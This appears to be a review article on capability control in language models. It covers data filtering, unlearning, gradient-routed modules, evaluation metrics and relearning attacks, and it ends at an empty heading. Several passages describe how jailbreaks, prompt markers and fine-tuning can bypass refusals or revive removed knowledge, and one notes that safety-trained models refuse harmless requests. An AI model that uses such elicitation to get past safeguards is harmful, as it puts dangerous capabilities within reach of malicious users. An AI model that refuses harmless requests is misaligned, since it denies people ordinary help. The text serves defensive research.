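# Tradeoffs in controlling what AI models can do: core performance, retained capability, forget performance and cost

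## What capability control is and what it has to balance

Capability control means limiting which kinds of task an artificial intelligence model can do, as distinct from training the model to decline them. The models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. This training does not select among subjects, so a model trained on enough biomedical literature will be good at biomedicine for everyone who uses it. Capability control tries to keep some abilities out of a model, or to build the model so that its developer can remove them later, with as little harm as possible to its other abilities. Every known method lowers general performance, damages neighbouring abilities that should have stayed, removes the targeted ability only shallowly, or takes extra computing power and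 engineers' time.

### The dual-use problem

The knowledge needed to manufacture a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop a biological weapon. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) starts from this overlap and the choice it forces on a developer whose model is strong in virology. Releasing the model as it is gives a capable assistant to vaccine laboratories and to anyone else who opens an account, including would-be weapon makers, while withholding it denies the assistant to all of them. Ethicists writing about biology called this the dual-use dilemma long before language models existed.

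Developers already soften the choice by vetting some customers and giving them a stronger model than the public gets. In the blog post that accompanies their paper, Roland and colleagues object that this tiered access applies to whole models and whole accounts. A laboratory vetted for virology also gets everything else the strong model can do, including attacks on computer networks, while a customer who fails the vetting gets a model that is weaker in every area. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A safeguard that edits the weights affects every user of a deployment, so the developer can't withhold a capability from anonymous users without also withholding it from vetted defenders. To treat the two groups differently, the developer needs either a separate filter policy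 for each customer, which works outside the weights, or a separate model to train, evaluate and maintain.

In computer security, the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is to give each user only the permissions that the task requires. *No More, No Less* (2026) applies this principle to language models and challenges the habit of exposing a model's full capabilities to every user. It also warns that a developer could use such controls for opaque censorship or discriminatory access tiers. That warning applies to all the methods below, since none of them requires the withheld capability to be dangerous.

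### The basic terms

Roland and colleagues define a capability informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A capability profile is the set of capabilities that the developer wants one deployed version of a model to have. To make these ideas workable, they divide the training data into N text datasets. Dataset 1 is the core data, general material that every version should handle, and each of the others corresponds to one special capability.

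The main experiment uses five datasets, one for the core and one for each of four special domains. The core consists of educational web pages, general scientific papers, and code in every language but Lisp. The special domains are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, stands in for a company's private codebase. The core has about 16 billion tokens, and each special domain has roughly 40 million, about 0.25% as many.

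A profile S is a subset of {1, …, N} that always contains 1, the core. The retain set is the rest of S, and the forget set is every special domain not in S. With four special domains, the simplest useful collection has five profiles.

| Profile | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Core alone | empty | virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp |
| Core and virology | virology | cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp |
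| Core and cybersecurity | cybersecurity | virology, nuclear physics, Lisp |
| Core and nuclear physics | nuclear physics | virology, cybersecurity, Lisp |
| Core and Lisp | Lisp | virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics |

The general public would use the model in the first row, and the vaccine laboratory would use the one in the second. Virology is therefore in the forget set for the public's model but in the retain set for the laboratory's, so "forgetting" is always relative to a profile. Four domains allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles if a method lets the developer combine the domains freely. Many papers on unlearning use "retain set" for everything outside the forget set, including general text.

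Each profile then has three scores. Core performance is how well the model does on general data, retain performance is how well it does on the special domains the profile keeps, and forget performance is how well it still does on the domains the profile removes, so a lower forget score is better. For each score, Roland and colleagues measure the model's prediction loss on text held out of training and convert it into a compute ratio by comparing the model with a baseline of the same size trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the fraction of the baseline's training that it took the baseline to reach the same loss.

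A low forget score can mean that the ability is gone or that it is present but not showing. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these removal and suppression, and they point out that many methods meant to remove an ability only suppress it. The usual way to tell the two apart is to attack the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on examples from the forgotten domain, and then score it again. The second score is called the elicited forget performance. If it is much higher than the first, the ability was still present before the fine-tuning.

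### How the methods work

With data filtering, the developer labels the corpus, removes the documents in the forget set, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. The laboratory's version trains on core data and virology only. A model that never trained on the material has no dormant ability for an attacker to revive, so researchers treat filtering as the reference for other methods. But each profile needs its own complete training run, and the labels have to catch nearly everything. Pretraining corpora are too large for people to read, so developers rely on keyword lists and small classifiers. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents. Even with perfect labels, a model may be able to piece together some of the missing knowledge from the harmless facts that remain.

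Post-hoc unlearning begins with a finished model that has learned everything, and trains it further to spoil its performance on the forget set. The crude version runs ordinary training backwards, adjusting the weights so that the loss on forget text rises. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argued that the behaviour such a procedure aims at is unpredictable and may include hallucination, and proposed an explicit target, now known as MaxEnt: on forget text, the model should spread its probability over all possible next tokens as evenly as it can. Evenness has a standard measure, entropy, so the developer minimises

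w × (loss on the data to keep) − (entropy of the predictions on forget text),

where the weight w says how much damage to the rest is tolerable. Another widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), acts on the model's internal activations instead of its predictions. It pushes the activations that forget text produces toward a random direction and holds those of other text in place. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, see the weakness of the whole family in where it operates. Hazardous and general knowledge share the same parameters, so an edit aimed at one disturbs the other, and the edit tends to cover the knowledge up instead of taking it out. With several profiles the developer must also repeat the procedure for each one and keep a separate model every time.

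In model branching, the developer trains a base model on core data alone, so the base has no special domains to forget. The developer then fine-tunes a separate branch on each special domain, usually mixing in some core text to preserve general ability (called rehearsal). In FT-Full, each branch is a full copy of the model, and fine-tuning can change all its parameters. FT-LoRA freezes the base and trains a small adapter for each domain, so the developer can attach a virology adapter for a laboratory and leave it off for everybody else. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. In the 800-million-parameter model of Roland and colleagues, a 1,600 by 6,400 matrix holds about 10.2 million numbers, while a pair of thin matrices of rank 128 holds about 1.0 million, a tenth as many. An adapter this small may not have room for everything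 in a domain.

### Gradient routing and GRAM

Each step of training has two halves. In the forward pass the network computes a prediction; in the backward pass it computes gradients, which tell the optimiser how to adjust each parameter so that the loss falls. In ordinary training every batch of text can adjust every parameter, and this is how virology comes to be spread through the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed to control which text adjusts which parameters. Their device is a mask on the gradients. If a layer produces the output a, and m is a mask that depends on the text, the layer passes on

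m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant when the gradients are computed backwards. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction does not change. The gradient flowing back through the layer, however, is multiplied by m: with m = 1 the layer learns from this text as usual, and with m = 0 nothing flows back through that output.

Cloud and colleagues turned this into a method for removing a capability, called Expand, Route, Ablate. They add extra neurons to chosen layers and train the model from scratch, steering the updates from forget text into those neurons. They then delete the neurons and train for a few steps on other text to repair the damage. Ablation means deleting or switching off part of a network.

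Shilov and colleagues refined the method and called it selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a few attention heads and some of the hidden units in every layer for the unwanted domain. Text labelled "forget" passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved parameters. Text labelled "retain" passes through the network with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text without a confident label updates all the parameters as normal. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

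SGTM, as Shilov and colleagues tested it, removes one domain. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method of Roland and colleagues, handles several in a single run and lets the developer switch each of them separately. It starts from the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, whose layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. GRAM leaves one large core MLP in each layer and puts a small additional MLP beside it for each special domain. In the 800-million-parameter model the core MLP has 6,400 hidden units and each of the four modules has 640. If h is the input to this part of the layer, the output is

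E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h),

where E₁ is the core MLP, the others are the modules for the four domains, and each m is 1 or 0 according to whether the module is on. Many large models have a superficially similar design, the mixture of experts, in which a learned router picks a few sub-networks for each token. GRAM has no such router. During training the label on the data decides which modules are on, and after training the developer does.

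A batch of core text usually passes through and updates only the core network, whose MLP is always on. For some fraction of these batches, the training program also switches on one module at random, and the batch updates that module too. This is meant to make the core perform well with a module switched on as well as alone, because the laboratory will use its version for ordinary work with the virology module on.

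Now suppose the batch is virology. The core MLP and the virology module both take part in the forward pass, so the module can build on what the core has learned about English, chemistry and the layout of a scientific paper. In the backward pass, the virology module always updates. The rest of the network (the core MLP, attention layers and embeddings) updates with a probability the developer chooses and otherwise stays frozen for that batch. The modules for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp are off and don't update. Over the whole training run, much of the knowledge specific to virology ends up in the virology module.

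The developer then serves a profile by setting the m's. The laboratory gets m = 1 for virology and 0 for the rest. The public gets 0 for every module or, if the developer publishes the weights, a file with the modules deleted. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and as of July 2026 Anthropic, which collaborated on it, had not applied it to its production models.

GRAM and SGTM both require a new pretraining run, so developers can't apply them to a finished model. Jin and colleagues propose REX, which can be applied to finished mixture-of-experts models. They count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text, then copy the experts with the largest excess for hazardous text. They weaken the originals and continue training, with hazardous text updating only the copies and general text updating only the original experts. They then delete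 the copies and apply RMU lightly to what remains.

Vanagas and colleagues also aim to give different users different access within one set of weights, but they do not assign knowledge to parts of the model in advance. They rewrite the MLP matrices so that the developer can reduce each one to a chosen rank, then search for the combination of reductions that lowers performance most in a given domain and least in the others. This protects only against people who query the model, because, as they state, someone who has the weights can train the ability back.

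### Refusals and classifiers

The most widely used safeguards, refusal training and classifiers, act on a model's behaviour and leave its capabilities in place. Refusal training shows a model harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines similar requests by itself. Classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those that look dangerous. Because the capability remains, a user who finds the right phrasing (a jailbreak) may be able to use it in full. Revising either safeguard costs little compared with a training run, and a developer can set a classifier differently for different customers.

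*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) presents leaving hazardous knowledge in the model as an advantage. Its method, Token Inoculation, trains a model to answer hazardous questions when a special marker opens its turn in the conversation and to refuse when the marker is missing. The developer's serving software writes the marker in a position that a user's message cannot reach. This gives selective access with a single model, but the protection depends entirely on the marker. The paper acknowledges the risk that an attacker could bypass it and find the knowledge intact.

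### A goal separate from alignment

Most developers treat restricting dangerous abilities as one part of alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that it should be a separate goal because alignment depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a teacher's question. They define capability control as setting limits that apply in every context, such as never giving anyone operational guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. They also argue that a developer who treats capability control as part of alignment will focus mainly on the training that follows pretraining and overlook what can be done before and after it.

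They sort the mechanisms into three layers. Data-based control shapes what the model trains on through filtering, careful curation, or synthetic text. Learning-based control changes weights or internal activations, and includes refusal training, learning from human preferences, unlearning, and adversarial training against simulated attacks. System-based control surrounds the finished model with system prompts, input and output filters, monitors that read its written reasoning, and rules on what information may reach which tool. They recommend using all three layers together because each fails differently. Filters miss documents, further training undoes learned restrictions, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can discard the surrounding system. Gradient routing doesn't fit neatly into any layer, since it needs labels as filtering does, acts on the weights during pretraining, and leaves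 the final decision until deployment.

Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections to capability control. The first is that a fully aligned model would restrain itself and need no further control. They reply that attackers manipulate context-dependent judgement. This is convincing for existing models, but a perfectly aligned model would presumably see through the manipulation. A better answer is that nobody can show that their model is perfectly aligned. The second objection is that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to remove without damaging its general reasoning. They concede that removal will be imperfect but maintain that it is still worth making the knowledge harder to recover, since most attackers have limited resources. That seems right, and it means that removal is a matter of degree, which developers have to measure.

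They also conjecture that capability control, rather than alignment itself, causes most of the performance loss known as the alignment tax. Their evidence is that safety-trained models tend to refuse harmless requests. This is suggestive at most, and they admit that the source of the loss is hard to isolate because current training pipelines closely entangle capability control with alignment.

Their usage differs from that of Roland and colleagues, and the difference matters for the vaccine laboratory. If a capability is forbidden in every context, no version of the model has it, so the laboratory can't use it, whereas access control gives the capability to some users and not others. Siddiqui and colleagues also count refusals and filters as capability control, whereas the narrower sense covers only limits on what the model can do.

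### Eight objectives

Roland and colleagues list eight things that a capability control method has to trade off against one another. A developer has a different reason to care about each.

- Core performance: every customer depends on the model's general ability, including the great majority who have no use for virology.
- Retain performance: the laboratory went through vetting to get a model that is good at virology, and a mediocre one wastes the effort.
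- Forget performance: the less the public version can do in the removed domain, the less a malicious user gains from it.
- Robustness to elicitation: a removal that a day of fine-tuning can undo offers little protection once the weights are public or stolen.
- Training cost: a single run at the frontier is so expensive that one run for each profile is out of the question for most developers.
- Inference cost: the active parameters, those that process each token, determine the computation per request, and the developer pays for it as long as the model is in service.
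- Memory: all stored parameters occupy hardware whether or not anybody is using them, so five separate models take five times the space of one, even if one of the five has a single customer.
- Implementation complexity: an unusual training procedure takes engineers' time and creates new ways for an expensive run to go wrong, and frontier developers may simply prefer to avoid it.

Some of these conflicts come from limited budgets, and others from the subject matter itself. Much of what a virologist knows is general molecular biology, which the core should keep. Roland and colleagues concede that where wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. They also hold that no single number can represent all eight objectives. One method is still clearly better than another, and is said to dominate it, if it is at least as good on every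 objective and better on at least one. When neither method dominates, the choice depends on which objectives matter most for the intended use.

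## Measuring what a model keeps and what it loses

A developer can say that one method dominates another only if the scores mean the same thing for every method and every domain. Most scores in this field are based on prediction loss, which takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to small changes even in small models. But a difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, and an average over a large test set can obscure where the model got worse.

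### Two test beds

Roland and colleagues run their comparisons on two collections of text. The first, Simple Stories, contains about two million short children's stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They treat the first four topics alphabetically (*A Deadline or Time Limit*, *Alien Encounters*, *Bygone Eras* and *Cultural Traditions*) as the removable capabilities and pool the other 44 as the core. The models are tiny, with 8 layers and about 26 million parameters, and train for a single pass over the data. In the GRAM version, the core MLP has 1,856 hidden units and each module has 192, so the core plus one active module matches the baseline's 2,048. The researchers also use this set to test the methods' settings and to raise the number of removable topics to 20.

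The other test bed is the dual-use set, which uses models of 800 million parameters and has virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code as the removable domains. Of the 16 billion core tokens, 13.4 billion come from web pages, 2.4 billion from code and only 160 million from general scientific papers. Three of the four removable domains also consist largely of scientific papers, so a model trained on virology papers could predict new ones better just from having learned how papers format headings, citations and formulas. To control for this, the researchers added the general papers, which cover other subjects and were processed the same way, so that every model would be trained on the format. Differences between scores should then reflect the subject.

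The labels in the dual-use set come from the source of the text. A paper from the virology collection counts as virology, while an educational web page counts as core whatever it discusses. Some of those pages presumably explain how viruses work, so even a model trained without virology papers is still trained on a little virology.

### From loss to compute ratio

The loss on a token of held-out text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss on a dataset is the average over its tokens. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the right token, and a loss of 2.10 to 12.2%. Whether that drop matters depends on how much training it takes to make up the difference, which the compute ratio measures. Roland and colleagues calculate this ratio separately for each dataset, in four steps.

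1. While the baseline trains, they measure its loss on held-out text about 100 times, at equal intervals.
2. They fit a curve to these measurements, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−a). Here s is the number of training steps, A sets the height of the curve, a sets how steeply it falls, and s₀ shifts it sideways to fit the early part of training.
3. They invert the curve. The baseline reached a given loss ℓ at step L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/a) − s₀.
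4. They divide the step for the controlled model's final loss by the step for the baseline's final loss.

In the last step, they divide by the step count that the fitted curve gives for the baseline's final loss, rather than the number of steps the baseline actually took. This way, a systematic error in the fit affects both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

Suppose the baseline ends at a loss of 2.00 and the controlled model at 2.10, and let s₀ be 0. Then A cancels as well, and the compute ratio is

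(2.00 / 2.10)^(1/a).

If a = 0.1, this is 0.952 to the tenth power, or about 0.61. If a = 0.05, it is 0.952 to the twentieth power, or about 0.38. So the same gap of 0.10 puts the controlled model level with the baseline 61% of the way through training in one domain and 38% of the way in another. (A positive s₀ would lower both figures.)

This is because the second curve is flatter. Doubling the training multiplies the loss by 2^(−a), which lowers a loss of 2.00 to 1.87 when a = 0.1 but only to 1.93 when a = 0.05. When loss falls more slowly with training, a 0.1 rise in loss undoes more training. The starting loss also matters, since Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering a loss from 10 to 9, near random guessing, takes far less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2.

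These curves often include a constant for the loss that no amount of training removes. Roland and colleagues leave it out so they can invert the curve at any loss. A controlled model that beats the baseline then gets a finite ratio above 1. That ratio depends on extrapolating the curve past the end of the baseline's training, so it is less reliable than a ratio below 1.

Other researchers convert loss into compute differently, so a reader can compare methods within a paper but shouldn't compare ratios across papers. Shilov and colleagues fit a curve through the final losses of four ordinary models, ranging from 34 million to 254 million parameters. They report a compute penalty, which is 1 minus the ratio, as a percentage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, interpolate between unfiltered models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and report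 a slowdown, which is 1 divided by the ratio. Their largest slowdown, 7,000-fold on medical text, corresponds to a ratio of about 0.00014. Both papers compare against smaller models that have finished training, whereas Roland and colleagues compare against a model of the same size partway through training. A model partway through training is usually somewhat worse than a finished run of the same length would be, because developers lower the learning rate at the end of a run, which reduces the loss.

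### Core, retain and forget scores

For a profile S with retain set R and forget set F, the three scores are

core = CR(dataset 1)

retain = (1/|R|) × the sum of CR(dataset i) over the domains i in R

forget = (1/|F|) × the sum of CR(dataset i) over the domains i in F

where CR is the compute ratio and |R| is the number of domains in R. For the vaccine laboratory, the retain score is the ratio on virology, and the forget score is the average of the ratios on the other three special domains. An ideal model would score at least 1 on core and retain and 0 on forget. The elicited forget performance uses the forget formula again after the fine-tuning attack.

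Roland and colleagues then average each score over the five profiles, except that the public's profile has no retain score because it keeps no special domain. They train each method three times with different random seeds, and the error bars are 90% confidence intervals over those runs. The error bars show how much the method varies between runs but don't include uncertainty about the baseline.

Averaging forget ratios across domains is convenient for comparing methods but risky for judging a release. A public model with forget ratios of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 has the same average, 0.43, as one with 0.43 in all three domains, yet it has hardly lost the third capability. A developer about to publish weights should look first at the domain with the highest forget ratio.

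### Why a removed topic still scores about 0.78

On Simple Stories, the filtered models have an average forget score of 0.78, although they never saw a story labelled with the removed topics. This means that they predict stories on those topics about as well as the baseline did 78% of the way through its training, not that they know 78% of what there is to know about a removed topic such as aliens. Most of what the baseline learned from those stories was English grammar, a child's vocabulary and the way a short story moves from a problem to a happy ending, all of which the 44 core topics teach equally well.

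Roland and colleagues prompted each model with an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The baseline wrote that a spaceship landed in his backyard. The filtered model, which had no alien stories in its training data, and GRAM with the alien module off could both still tell a story, but neither wrote about aliens. The filtered model wrote about a dancing broomstick and a little robot named Kim, and GRAM wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

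On this test bed, the useful range of the forget score runs from 1, which means no removal, down to about 0.78, the filtered model's score. So other scores should be compared with 0.78 rather than with zero. MaxEnt's 0.84 is nearly three quarters of the way from no removal to the filtered model, at least before any attack on the model. A score far below the filtered model's is usually a bad sign. DEMix, an earlier design that gives each domain its own MLP but has no shared core MLP, scored 0.26 on removed topics. It also scored 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep and 0.25 on the core, so it had learned very little.

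The share of a model's improvement that carries over from one domain to another depends on its size. Roland and colleagues speculate that small models improve on any domain mainly by learning general language, while more of larger models' improvement comes from learning the domain itself. This would explain why forget scores fall as models get larger.

### Multiple-choice tests

An alternative to measuring loss is to ask the model questions. The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Answering these questions is closer to what a malicious user would want from a model than predicting the next word of a paper. But the test is only useful if the baseline model can answer the questions. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and if the baseline is already near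 25%, the test can't show much loss of knowledge. Shilov and colleagues judged their 254-million-parameter models too small for WMDP. Rathi and Radford tried medical multiple-choice tests on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had worked, so they used these tests only on models of 1.8 billion parameters.

Guessing also distorts the results of models that can answer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) corrects for it by rescaling an accuracy R to

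(R − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25),

so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. This can change the verdict on a method. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, edits the weights of finished models and lowers the accuracy of one of them, Granite, on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 38.4% to 31.5%. That looks like a loss of less than a fifth. After the correction the score goes from 0.18 to 0.09, so the edit removed about half of what the model could do beyond guessing.

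*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* then multiplies the corrected score for general ability by a matching score for unlearning, which gives a single number between 0 and 1. One advantage is that a model that has forgotten everything scores zero. But a model that scores 0.5 for general ability and 0.9 for unlearning gets the same result as one with those scores reversed. A developer choosing between thorough removal that halves the model's usefulness and weak removal that leaves it intact therefore needs to see both scores.

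A low score on WMDP doesn't prove that a model has lost the hazardous ability either. Ronchetti cites audits in which low-scoring models showed the ability again after a jailbreak, a few friendly examples in the prompt, or light fine-tuning.

### When a few tokens carry the average

Average loss can also misrepresent how much a model has kept, because a few very badly predicted tokens can raise it as much as a small increase on every token. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 2.00 on each of 100 tokens of virology text. One controlled model has a loss of 2.30 on every token. Another matches the baseline on 97 tokens and has a loss of 12 on each of the other three. Both models have an average loss of 2.30 and, with a = 0.1, a compute ratio of about 0.25, but the second has kept nearly everything.

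When a method deletes part of a network, the rest has to make predictions without parameters it may have relied on, and it can end up giving certain words almost no probability. This can make the model worse than one that guesses evenly. Guessing evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so a model with a loss of 12 does worse than that. The damage is also easy to repair, because raising the probability of those words in every context recovers much of the performance.

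Shilov and colleagues make that repair themselves before they measure. After training, they add one adjustable number to the model's output for each token in the vocabulary and tune these numbers to minimise

(loss on forget text) + 100 × (loss on retain text).

The heavy weight on retain text stops the repair from sacrificing general ability. The repair is applied to every method, including filtering, with full access to the forget text. A simple shift in word frequencies can't fix the forget loss that remains afterwards. A plot of individual token losses on biology text shows that SGTM made many tokens moderately harder to predict, without a long tail of extreme values.

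Roland and colleagues take a short technical sentence from each of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics and shade each token by how much its loss rises when the capability is off. In the nuclear sentence, the loss rises on words such as "fission" and "scission" and barely changes on function words and ordinary vocabulary. This is compatible with the broad shift that Shilov and colleagues found, because the two checks test for different faults. Removing a domain should raise the loss on the domain's own terms but not on words like "the", and over a large body of text it should raise the loss moderately on many such terms rather than enormously on a few.

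The shaded sentences are weaker evidence than the plot because the researchers chose them as illustrations and based the quantitative claim on the averages. The same pattern appears with MaxEnt, even though fine-tuning largely reverses MaxEnt's effect. A token-level check can therefore show that a method affected the right words, but not that the knowledge behind them is gone.

### Damage next to the removed domain

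Averages over the core have the opposite problem, because they can hide severe damage to a small part of it. Suppose molecular biology makes up 1% of the core test text, and a clumsy removal of virology raises the loss on it from 2.00 to 2.50. If the rest of the core also has a loss of 2.00 and doesn't change, the core loss rises to 2.005. With a = 0.1, the core score is still about 0.98, but the compute ratio on molecular biology alone is about 0.11, a drop the vaccine laboratory would quickly notice.

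Shilov and colleagues show the effect with real models. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to remove, and measured general knowledge (culture, geography and history) separately from the subjects closest to biology. The table gives their compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could match the result with 38% less compute.

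| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Filtering out biology | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Filtering out biology and the related subjects | −15% | 67% | 96% |

The stricter filter carries a 67% penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment, shown in the middle column. Without that column it would look like the better filter, because it removes slightly more biology and improves general knowledge. (General knowledge improves because the filtered runs spend the same compute on more text about general subjects.) SGTM's 5% penalty on general knowledge is likewise a poor guide to its effect on medical questions.

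The remedy is to test subjects close to the target separately. Rathi and Radford target medical knowledge and measure loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from unrelated fields, using biology as an early warning. By measuring biology separately, they found that, at an equal loss on medical text, filtering out individual tokens harmed biology less than filtering out whole documents.

Some damage from unlearning shows up only when a query contains both forget and retain content. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning where the forget and retain sets overlap, combines forget and retain questions in one query and finds that models trained with popular unlearning methods then do badly on the retain questions. It also takes ordinary general-knowledge questions and replaces one wrong option with a term from the forget set. Models trained with methods that lower the probability of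 forget text still did well on these questions and sometimes improved, presumably because the planted option had become less likely. Models trained with RMU, which scrambles the activations that such terms produce, lost a good deal of accuracy, although the questions were unrelated to the forget set.

These tests assume that a tester can sort each piece of text into what the model should forget and what it should retain. Ronchetti gives three reasons why this is hard for dual-use subjects. Defensive and offensive work use the same technical vocabulary, a model's early and middle layers represent both in much the same way, and networks store more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts share parameters. For example, a question about how a viral protein binds to a human cell belongs to virology, molecular biology and vaccine design. A method's score depends partly on how the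 tester labels such a question, because a method that keeps the knowledge looks as if it removed too little when the label is "forget", and one that removes it looks as if it removed too much when the label is "retain".

### Harmful and benign uses of one concept

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, try to avoid this by pairing a text that uses a concept harmfully with one that uses the same concept benignly. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. The harmful texts are answers by an older model, GPT-3.5, to prompts designed to elicit unsafe behaviour. GPT-5 identified the concept in each prompt and wrote the benign text, with human annotators supervising.

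The researchers fine-tune a model on both halves, apply an unlearning method to the harmful half, and ask the model harmful and benign questions about each concept. Another language model grades the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. For a concept c, the contextual separation is

separation(c) = helpfulness(c) − harmfulness(c),

and the overall score is the average over concepts, weighted by the number of questions. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

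| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then unlearned with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Original fine-tuned on benign answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Original fine-tuned on benign answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

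Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the harmful texts less well, would be the best unlearning method if only harmfulness counted, but it suppresses the benign answers almost as much. RMU has the best separation of the four methods, with half the score of the model that never saw the harmful texts. Separation depended more on the concept than on the method. On this model, automation was among the three worst-separated concepts for all four methods, but on the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct it was among the three best-separated for three of the four. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one concept or model carries over to another.

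A method can raise its separation score by making answers more helpful without making the model any safer. The original Llama is about as harmless as the unlearned versions ever get, and its separation is low only because the grader found its answers unhelpful. Kale and Harris also warn that the harmful and benign texts come from different models and may differ in style, which would make them easy for an unlearning method to tell apart. Their benchmark covers fraud and disinformation but not the worst hazards, because they leave out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism.

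A bigger reservation is that separation measures behaviour rather than capability. The version with refusals beats every unlearning method in the study, although it clearly still has the capability. A model that can explain convincingly how to defend against phishing can probably also write a phishing email. GRAM and filtering don't try to separate the two, since they remove a whole domain, including its benign uses. ConceptGuard is most useful to a developer who has to leave a concept in the profile and wants to know whether a cheaper safeguard spares its legitimate uses.

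### From a base model to a product

Roland and colleagues evaluate base models, which have only learned to continue text. Models released as products are trained further to follow instructions and favor answers that people rate highly. Loss on virology papers does not measure whether such a product can answer a virologist's question, plan an experiment or find the mistake in a protocol. Roland and colleagues argue that loss strongly predicts these abilities, but acknowledge that it may not measure them completely. That relationship was found in ordinary models and might not hold as closely for a network with a module missing.

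Rathi and Radford found that, at least for filtering, a gap in loss corresponded to a gap in usable ability. They were wary of relying on loss because their method directly changes the loss on medical tokens, so they also instruction-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models and tested them as a user would. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline in the subjects they were meant to keep. On commonly searched health questions, a grading model rated the token-filtered models' answers a quarter as coherent and relevant as the baseline's and a tenth as correct.

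No such test exists yet for GRAM. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how GRAM or FT-LoRA interacts with instruction training, which could reinforce or erode the separation between capabilities. For example, if the instruction data includes biology problems and the training updates the core, the core may relearn some of what pretraining had steered into the virology module. A forget score measured before instruction training would not reflect this, so a developer who relies on the score should measure it again on the version that customers will use.

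## Testing whether a removed capability can be recovered

A model that never learned virology can have the same forget score as one that learned it and then went through unlearning, so the score alone is not enough to determine whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

The difference matters most when people outside the company can train the model, either because the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or customers can pay to fine-tune the model. These people may restore the capability without trying to. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to lower Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 58.3% to 47.9%. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless text alone, and its accuracy rose to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss.

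Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why the knowledge returns so quickly. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget text and found the directions along which these vary most. A handful of directions account for most of the variation, and many different texts share them. Unlearning mostly moves the activations along these directions, and fine-tuning moves them back. For one direction, they derive roughly

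share of the change undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If T is large enough to undo 95% of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The formula relies on a linear approximation of the network, and the remedy based on it has had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues modified RMU to act on the low-variance directions, but this lowered accuracy after relearning only slightly on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, from 54.6% to 53.9%. The same change to a version of RMU that already removed the dominant directions from its gradients lowered accuracy after relearning from 50.5% to 43.3%.

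### A fixed amount of fine-tuning

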